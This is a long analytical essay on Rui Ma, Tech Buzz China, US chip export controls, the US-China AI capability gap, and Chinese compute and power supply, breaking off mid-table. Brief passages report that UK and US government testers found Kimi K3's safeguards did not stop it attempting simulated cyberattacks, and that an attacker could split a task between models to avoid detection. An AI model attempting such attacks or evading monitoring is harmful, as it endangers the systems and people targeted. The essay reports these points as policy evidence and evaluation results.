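# Rui Ma and Tech Buzz China on US–China AI Competition and Export Controls

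## Who Rui Ma is, what Tech Buzz China publishes, and the chip controls at issue

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst of Chinese technology who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2018 she founded Tech Buzz China, which began as a podcast and is now a research and newsletter business that also takes foreign investors and executives to visit companies in China. Much of her recent work concerns China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry. The industry depends on AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which ones companies may sell to China. It has tightened and loosened those limits several times, and the Chinese government has at times held its own companies back from buying chips that the United States allowed.

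### Ma's career and business

Ma studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to ChinaFile's profile *Rui Ma*, she worked for a decade in private equity and mergers at Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and the Raine Group, in Silicon Valley and China, and was also an investment partner at 500 Startups, a fund for young companies. Ma told Leong (2026), in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, that she later spent two years at a small AI startup in Silicon Valley, where she oversaw sales and some operations. The startup was probably Alphawatch.AI, since The Why Podcast's *Tech in China* (2023) introduced her as that company's chief operating officer. She has also advised AI companies and founded a school that teaches AI, according to AI Proem's *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*.

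Her publication has changed with the industry. She told Leong that in 2023 at least half of its research was still about e-commerce. Now it covers AI and robotics almost exclusively, with some new energy and "a little semiconductors as they relate to AI". By her own account, then, chips are a small part of what she follows, and she looks at them from the perspective of the companies that use them.

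The newsletter has free and paid tiers, with hundreds of paying subscribers according to Reletter's directory entry *Tech Buzz China Insider*. Some articles draw on interviews from Six Degrees Intelligence, a firm that sells access to industry insiders, as ChinaTalk, the website of Tech Buzz China writer Ed Sander, explained when the partnership began. The trips are sold separately. Ma spends two to four weeks of every quarter in China, partly to lead them. Two trips in April 2026 took about 30 investors, founders and operators from more than ten countries to electric-car, AI and robotics companies in four cities. In *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready*, Ma (2026) shared her impressions of the trips with all readers but kept a selection of interesting companies for subscribers. She also runs an investment syndicate, a group of investors who buy into startups together. According to AngelList's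 *Invest with Tech Buzz China*, the syndicate targets companies whose Chinese founders want to sell abroad.

All of this sells better the more foreigners believe that Chinese technology deserves their attention. Ma told Leong that investors cannot get away from what Chinese companies are doing, wherever they put their money. She may well be right, but the argument also helps sell her trips. Still, she can sell the newsletter and the trips without flattering the industry. Her April account is sceptical about humanoid robots in the home and finds plenty of waste and hype in the industry. The syndicate gives her a more direct stake, because it earns money only if Chinese founders succeed, but AngelList shows just one expected deal a year.

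Another concern is that the trips depend on companies as hosts. In the podcast years, Ma told Telum Media, in *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*, that the show never invited company representatives, out of concern for objectivity. Much of what the hosts told the April visitors was confidential, so readers have Ma's conclusions without most of the material behind them.

### Whose view is whose

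When Tech Buzz China relaunched its paid membership, it named Sander and a colleague, Freya, as the main creators of new articles, and Ma said she would step back to spend more time on startup investing. A Tech Buzz China article therefore doesn't necessarily reflect Ma's views, and only what she signed or said can be attributed to her.

Ma signed the introduction to her April 2026 account and wrote it in the first person, so the remark in it that the Chinese AI market "is not one race" is hers. Tech Buzz China's analysis of chips had Ryan Cunningham as its lead author, so its judgements are primarily his. The translated Weijin Research article on electric power is still weaker evidence of Ma's views, because an editor can think a piece is worth translating without agreeing with it.

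Interviews carry a subtler risk, because readers can easily mistake the host's framing for the guest's. Leong, the host, opened their conversation by declining to treat AI as a "horse race" between Silicon Valley and China. Ma's first answer addressed another part of the question, the prospect of very cheap AI, which she attributed to Chinese customers' price sensitivity. Reader comments below the newsletter's posts represent only those readers' views.

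### Accelerators, training, inference and open weights

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations in AI models, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Its H20 and H200 chips belong to the Hopper generation, and its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are more powerful. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Compute is the computing power that these chips provide, which a company can own or rent from someone else's data centre.

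Models need compute for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and it takes more compute as the number of users and the length of the answers grow.

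Training and inference make different demands on hardware, and Nvidia designed the H20 around that difference. It introduced the chip in late 2023 to comply with American rules, as the research firm Rhodium Group explained in *Back to the Future*. Nvidia cut the chip's calculating power, making it poor for training large models, but strengthened its memory, making it good for inference. The H20 is therefore less of a concern for a government that wants to stop China from building the most capable models, often called frontier models, than for one that wants to slow diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across the Chinese economy.

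Software also ties customers to hardware. Developers program Nvidia chips with the company's own tools, CUDA, and moving that work to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and money. A domestic stack would replace the American chips, networking and software together.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. People loosely call such models open source, though a developer may release the parameters and keep the training data private. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train it, but still needs compute to run it.

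### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, released the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them with effect from 17 November 2023. In that document, the bureau said it aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernise its armed forces.

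Rhodium Group calls the approach of these years "freeze-in-place". The US government capped the performance of chips sold to China at a fixed level, so that the gap would widen as American hardware improved. The alternative is a "sliding scale", under which American companies may sell better chips as Chinese ones catch up. The argument for a sliding scale is that under a fixed cap, Huawei would take over the Chinese market as soon as its chips matched the ones American companies were allowed to sell.

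The Trump administration tried both in 2025. On 9 April it restricted the H20 by letter to Nvidia, without a final rule. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would apply for H20 licences again, after assurances from the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Officials also said that the ban had always been a bargaining chip. Rhodium Group noted that nobody had said so before, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no trade of chips for rare earths, so the bargaining explanation looks like one devised afterwards.

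The Chinese government did not welcome the H20 back. In the same month, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that might allow surveillance or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the allegation. Wang and Delach found further objections in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a Georgetown University survey of Chinese commentary. Chinese writers pointed out that the United States had halted H20 sales without warning and could do so again. They also feared that imports would deepen reliance on CUDA and take customers from Chinese chipmakers when those firms most needed them. Writers on the other side argued that China was short of high-end compute and would fall behind without the best chips it could get.

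### The H200 and the Chinese response

On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published by MERICS, a German institute for research on China.

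The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed denial, but would now decide case by case for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must show that American customers will suffer no delay, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch. The aim had also shifted, as the Bureau now wrote of maintaining American "technological superiority" and cited the benefits of US leadership in AI.

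Few chips shipped at first, and both governments contributed to that. Wang and Delach recount that the State Department pressed for tighter terms and a security review. In January the Chinese government approved orders for about 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but also steered companies towards domestic chips. Jordamøn (2026), in the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game*, reported that Chinese customs officers were told that same month to block H200 imports. Both reports could be true if approval to order the chips did not include permission to import them, but the source for the customs report is weaker than the source for the approvals.

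American testimony supports the general picture. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, telling Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" he described included Hong Kong. By late August the Chinese government was letting in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned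 users abroad.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November. But the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecasts, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His view fits the slow first half of the year better than the third quarter's $2.4 billion of sales, so "discouraged" describes the Chinese policy more accurately than "banned".

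### Overseas subsidiaries and rented compute

Chinese companies had meanwhile turned to data centres in Southeast Asia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in mainland China or Macau, even if that company operates elsewhere. China's Ministry of Commerce protested. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports interviews with lawyers who saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. The January rule supports their reading, since it already applied the presumption of denial to such companies.

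Renting was the larger gap, because a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia without owning or importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Under a presidential order, the text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but this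 does not change which chips it covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but it applies according to where the data centre's customers or their parent companies are based.

The rule came days after Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Before the rule, the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

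The official purpose is again security. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule cites the use of advanced models for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Consistent with that reasoning, it exempts data centres that serve the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which the bureau does not regard as the same kind of threat. But the rule also covers the training of commercial models with no known military use, which makes more sense if the aim is to keep a general lead in AI. The Associated Press describes the ban on the most advanced chips as an attempt to keep an edge over China. The dependence that Lutnick hoped for in 2025 is a third aim, which conflicts with the other two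 because it requires selling China more.

The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although the Associated Press had reported that it applied immediately. Gonzalez (2026) was still presenting it to compliance officers as news on 3 December, in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. The public may comment until about 18 January 2027, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until about 17 February to get licences.

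## Whether the United States and China are running the same AI race

Describing American and Chinese AI development as a race implies that there is one finish line and one winner. Some people define the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, while others define it as having the most capable model. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

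### Ma's argument

In a short passage of her account of the April 2026 trips, Ma wrote that the Chinese AI market is not one race. She said that Chinese AI companies all respect Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but are not all trying to become it. Baichuan has moved towards applications for specific industries. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, went into services, and other labs hired its researchers. StepFun, which her group visited, had just raised $2.5 billion to develop small and mid-sized models for cars and other devices. Other companies specialise in getting more work out of scarce chips.

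The argument starts from what these companies sell. A carmaker that wants a dashboard assistant needs a model that is cheap and small enough to run in the car, and the most capable model is too expensive and too large for that. If many Chinese companies sell into markets like this one, their success depends on cost and on getting models into use, and a ranking of top models can't predict it. Ma herself drew this conclusion about robotics, where she doubts that the biggest model will be enough to win.

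But two of Ma's examples, Baichuan and 01.AI, may have changed course because they couldn't keep up at the frontier. If so, they are evidence that there was a race and that they lost it. Ma also noted that many Chinese companies still release very large models because this helps them market themselves and raise money, so their investors evidently still care about the frontier. In March 2025 she had written that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, had chosen research on superintelligence over sales. Some Chinese companies are therefore in the race that Sacks has in mind.

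Her remark is also about the market inside China. One could say much the same of the United States, where many AI companies build robots or office software, yet the two countries might still be racing at the frontier. The wider claim needs evidence about national priorities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave some to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He testified that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributed this partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the US congressional commission USCC, likewise contrasts American investment in frontier models with Chinese open development and rapid deployment.

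David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, disagrees because he expects compute to be decisive and thinks the American advantage in it is growing. Anthropic also regards compute as the main thing holding Chinese labs back, though it competes with those labs and would gain from tighter limits on them. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI, so he and Feith disagree mainly about how much else the two countries are competing for.

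### Risk capital and talent

Apart from chips, Ma thinks the United States clearly leads in risk capital, meaning money from investors who can afford to lose it. She says ChatGPT could not have come from China, at least at first, because OpenAI's early research had no clear product or customer, and nobody could say what success would look like. Private Chinese investors want commercial results sooner than that. The state will wait decades for nuclear power, but it needs a plan before it will fund something. Much of the money in Chinese technology also comes from state-linked funds, whose managers face heavy pressure to avoid losses.

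Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it concerns something that didn't happen. Chan's figures show a large difference in investment but don't measure tolerance for risk. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. DeepSeek is a partial exception to Ma's account, and it got its money from its founder's hedge fund, which didn't have to answer to state investors in the same way.

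If Ma is right about capital, her "not one race" argument is less reassuring for China. Chinese companies would do well where the goal is already clear, as she thinks it is in robotics, but would tend to miss advances that begin as expensive, poorly defined research projects.

Ma thinks China's real overcapacity is in talent. Many engineers have spent years on narrow technical problems at provincial universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where foreign investors seldom look. People who disagree about policy mostly agree that Chinese researchers are good. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese labs world-class, and Chan notes that up to half the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. INSEAD Knowledge reports that five leaders of a group of Hangzhou technology companies studied at local universities and only one at Harvard, which fits Ma's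 point about where to look. None of this shows that China has more skilled people than its companies can use well.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI varied widely during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that China's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a July test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

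Two months later the gap looked much larger. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?"), Qi (祁, 2026) gives the latest scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best models from OpenAI and Google have 62. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47.

Much of that change came from the test itself, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version exposes a gap that older tests missed, and other evidence supports this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but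 eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private results probably deserve more weight.

Months are easier to interpret than percentages because they don't depend on how hard a test is. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. Shen reported a much shorter estimate, 100 days, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

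The estimates also depend on the statistical method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a fitted trend line can hide a sudden jump, which could underrate a new model such as Kimi K3. Based on these estimates and the revised index, a gap of seven to nine months seems a reasonable guess for late 2026, but the near-parity reported in the summer and autumn does not.

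Even a well-measured average hides differences between skills. Kimi K3 had just beaten American rivals at front-end coding, but it trailed the best American models in the tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average.

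A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. They found that the length AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind would manage tasks only about a quarter as long.

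Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Compute is an input, so it is better for predicting the gap than for measuring it. Chinese models lead on some measures of adoption. Chan reports that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but downloads are free and don't show how much anyone uses a model. American companies still earn far more directly from their models.

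### What site visits can show

Ma's own evidence comes from visiting companies, which can reveal things that no benchmark covers. In Liuzhou, a city in southern China, her group tried operating robots at a training centre that the local government funds. Each task needs 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, and many of the recorded movements are unusable. She asked whether data collected on one company's robots would work on another's, which matters because the city plans to sell the data. The attitude she met was that this could be solved later.

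Ma also came back less convinced that humanoid robots would soon help in the home. The best ones moved well but were much weaker at acting on their own and handling objects. Her hosts had good reason to want her to be more optimistic, so her doubts are more credible than praise alone would be.

But hosts choose what to show, and readers can't check what Ma heard in confidence. Visits are also a poor way to compare countries unless someone makes similar visits in both. About half of the April programme was on robotics, so Ma introduced her remarks on AI models as a shorter note. Those remarks are good evidence that StepFun and others have different business plans, but they can't show how far the companies are from the frontier or whether their plans will make money.

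### If AI automates AI research

The most serious challenge to Ma's argument is that the frontier race may decide the others. A lab with the best model can use it to build the next one, and AI that does research well could also improve robots, chips and factory software.

There is now some evidence that this has begun. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Outsiders can't easily check the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that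 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The estimate led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to move their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

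Suppose that such a speed-up doubled the pace of American labs, while Chinese labs, starting seven months behind, kept their present pace. After a year, American labs would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and Chinese labs one, so the gap would have grown from seven months' worth of progress to 19. American labs, at their doubled pace, would have covered those 19 months' worth in nine and a half months. The usual measure, months behind, would therefore rise only from seven to nine and a half, although the real difference had almost tripled.

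Chinese labs may not stay at their present pace. They use AI in their own research, and they learn from American models, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Qi worries that American companies are making this harder by blocking unauthorised distillation, just as those companies' models are speeding up their own research. He doesn't think the evidence yet shows a lasting American lead.

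Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia gives the best reply on Ma's side in *Q&A with Hao Chen*. He and Harvard Business School professor Meg Rithmire argue that a better model spreads through an economy only if local governments back it, manufacturers accommodate it, and suppliers learn. Chen cites Tesla, which had advanced self-driving software but still needed years of factory work to mass-produce competitive cars. Chan's account of Chinese strengths in manufacturing supports the same conclusion.

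This is a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker reason to think the frontier doesn't matter much. Chen himself calls breakthroughs in frontier models "arguably the most important upstream variable" and says that a model that understood the physical world would greatly help humanoid robots. Ma's description fits the Chinese market now, but whether it still will in a few years depends on how soon AI can do most of the research. She wrote it about six months before METR published its estimate.

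### Racing and safety

Believing there is a race can itself be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

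Suppose two teams know each other's capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader limits its safety to Δ/*e*. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 80% for a lead of 0.2 and 40% for a lead of 0.6.

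In this model, a close and hostile race is the most dangerous kind. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that a longer lead gives the leader more room for caution. But the model is based on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. If Ma is right that companies can succeed in several different ways, coming second is less damaging and there is less reason to cut corners. In either case, exaggerating how close the race is could do harm. Sacks used Kimi K3's results to argue for light regulation six days before the British and American testers published their much less alarming comparison of its cyber skills.

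Restrictions may also weaken safety work at Chinese labs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several people told the visitors that American limits on compute can make this worse. These people had an interest in seeing the limits lifted, but labs short of compute plausibly do cut safety research early. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Chan had already argued in April that both countries should consider common safety protocols, partly because an attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models to avoid detection.

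The two governments have started to talk. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", though Catherine Thorbecke reported that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials see AI only as an economic tool, but it doesn't show that they would accept limits on their own labs.

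Ma is more relaxed about these dangers. She told Leong that she is a techno-optimist and that a quiz had classed her as a "defensive accelerationist", a label for people who want to speed up technologies that protect against attack. She said she favours acceleration because AI will be useful against bad actors and for solving problems, and that she does not expect it to take over and destroy the world. She has also called the pace of change unsettling and noted that a report by Chinese scientists on the world in 2049 dwells little on existential risk. She has less reason than Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to fear a reckless winner, which may partly explain why the frontier race matters less to her. She does not appear to have said publicly whether she would support a safety agreement between the United States and China.

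## Whether China is short of computing power, and what export controls change

A country's computing power can be limited by its supply of electricity, its supply of chips, or how efficiently those chips use electricity. China has plenty of electricity but far fewer good chips than it wants. Its chips have also been inefficient, though the newest may be much less so. American export controls affect the chips but not the electricity. They limit the chips China can buy and, through restrictions on chipmaking equipment, the quality of the chips it can make.

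### Electricity

In August 2025, after touring Chinese AI companies, Ma wrote on X that people there "treated energy availability as a given" and that China considered it a "solved problem". *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune magazine article based on these posts, had a headline suggesting that the AI race might already be over. Ma had claimed much less, and she told Fortune that she was not an energy expert and had drawn her conclusion from meetings and conversations with insiders. The article's strongest claims came from David Fishman, a consultant who follows Chinese electricity. He said that China keeps 80% to 100% more generating capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15% more, and that the United States can't compete effectively on energy infrastructure.

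Other forecasts support Ma's narrower claim. Goldman Sachs expects China's spare electricity capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the world's data-centre demand, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. Fortune (2026) put that spare capacity at about 400 gigawatts. Some American utilities tell new data centres to wait years for a grid connection.

In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, from late 2025, Ma limited her claim to the near term and added numbers. She cited an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI industry will need, through 2030, only 1% to 5% of the power capacity the country added in the past five years, compared with 50% to 70% for the United States. She also wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in a year and the United States 51. Her summary dates those figures to 2023, but the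 Weijin Research article she was introducing makes clear that they are for 2024.

The 429-gigawatt figure overstates the difference, because capacity measures what power plants could produce at full output, and solar and wind farms, which account for much of China's new capacity, seldom reach it. China generates a little more than twice as much electricity as the United States. That is still a large advantage, but it doesn't provide computing hardware. In a separate note signed "Rui", Ma wrote that abundant electricity is necessary but "not sufficient to win", because data centres must also supply a lot of power to each rack, remove the heat and connect the chips well.

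### Turning electricity into computation

The Weijin article, which Ma published in translation, argues that China's power problem is efficiency. It compares two systems from 2025 by the energy they use per FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, uses about 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses 0.81, so the Huawei system needs 2.3 times the energy. Chinese data centres that use domestic chips can get subsidised electricity at about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents. The relative cost of electricity per FLOP is therefore:

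(1.87 ÷ 0.81) × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) ≈ 2.3 × 0.62 ≈ 1.4

Even with the subsidy, a Chinese company pays about 40% more than an American one for the electricity used for each calculation. Ma's summary correctly gives this as around 140% of the American cost, but the translation ends by wrongly saying that China spends "140% more electricity per FLOP". The Huawei system uses 130% more electricity per FLOP, and the total cost of that electricity is about 40% higher.

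The extra electricity cost is small next to the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, whose computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, cost $6.4 billion to build. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that equipment all year would cost about $83 million before cooling. If that is 40% more than the American cost, the difference is roughly $25 million a year. A company with cheap power and enough money could afford that, but it would still need the chips.

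Newer hardware may also have reduced the energy penalty. In Tech Buzz China's 2026 analysis of Chinese chips, Ryan Cunningham's team estimates that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950DT, uses about as much energy as Nvidia's GB300 for each token, the short piece of text that a model reads or writes at a time. The older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. These figures come from a model of the hardware and apply only to inference. Many Chinese data centres, including Horinger, still run the older chips.

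### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

A leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors circulated in July 2026. In the meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions for about four hours and reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) checked whether four Huawei accelerators were equivalent to one Blackwell chip.

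They found that the number of Huawei Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia GB300 depends on the job. It takes three to five for inference and eight to ten for frontier training. To write each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits inference. Huawei is closest to Nvidia in memory, where the GB300 has about twice the capacity and speed of the 950DT. Training needs much more arithmetic. It also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for inference but much too generous to Huawei for training.

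Price comparisons support the same conclusion. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's comparable B300 about $40,000. Per dollar, the two would then offer the same memory speed, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much calculation. Alvin Wang Graylin, who contributed to Asia Society's account of the Shanghai AI conference, was less impressed with Huawei for inference. He thought linking many weaker chips was a workable way to speed up training but did much less to lower the cost per token. He gave no figures, and Huawei hasn't published enough about its largest systems to settle the question.

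DeepSeek's V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, is often cited as proof that China no longer needs Nvidia. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training was done on them, though Huawei didn't say which stage. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most users chose the smaller version of V4, or 3 to 5 trillion if most chose the larger one. They put demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. So the chips could plausibly serve those customers and do much of the post-training, which is largely running the model and scoring its answers.

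It isn't known whether DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and its history gives some reason for doubt. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei later post-trained the larger V4 on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, but the group started from a model that DeepSeek had already built.

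### Training a large model without Nvidia

The best evidence of pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, known mainly for food delivery. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 50,000 Chinese-made processors.

LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of the groups for each token. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time, or 3% of the total. A standard rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six FLOPs per active parameter per token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens, so the total is about:

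6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

If the model had used all its parameters for every token, it would have needed 33 times as much. To get from FLOPs to days, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham had to make several assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
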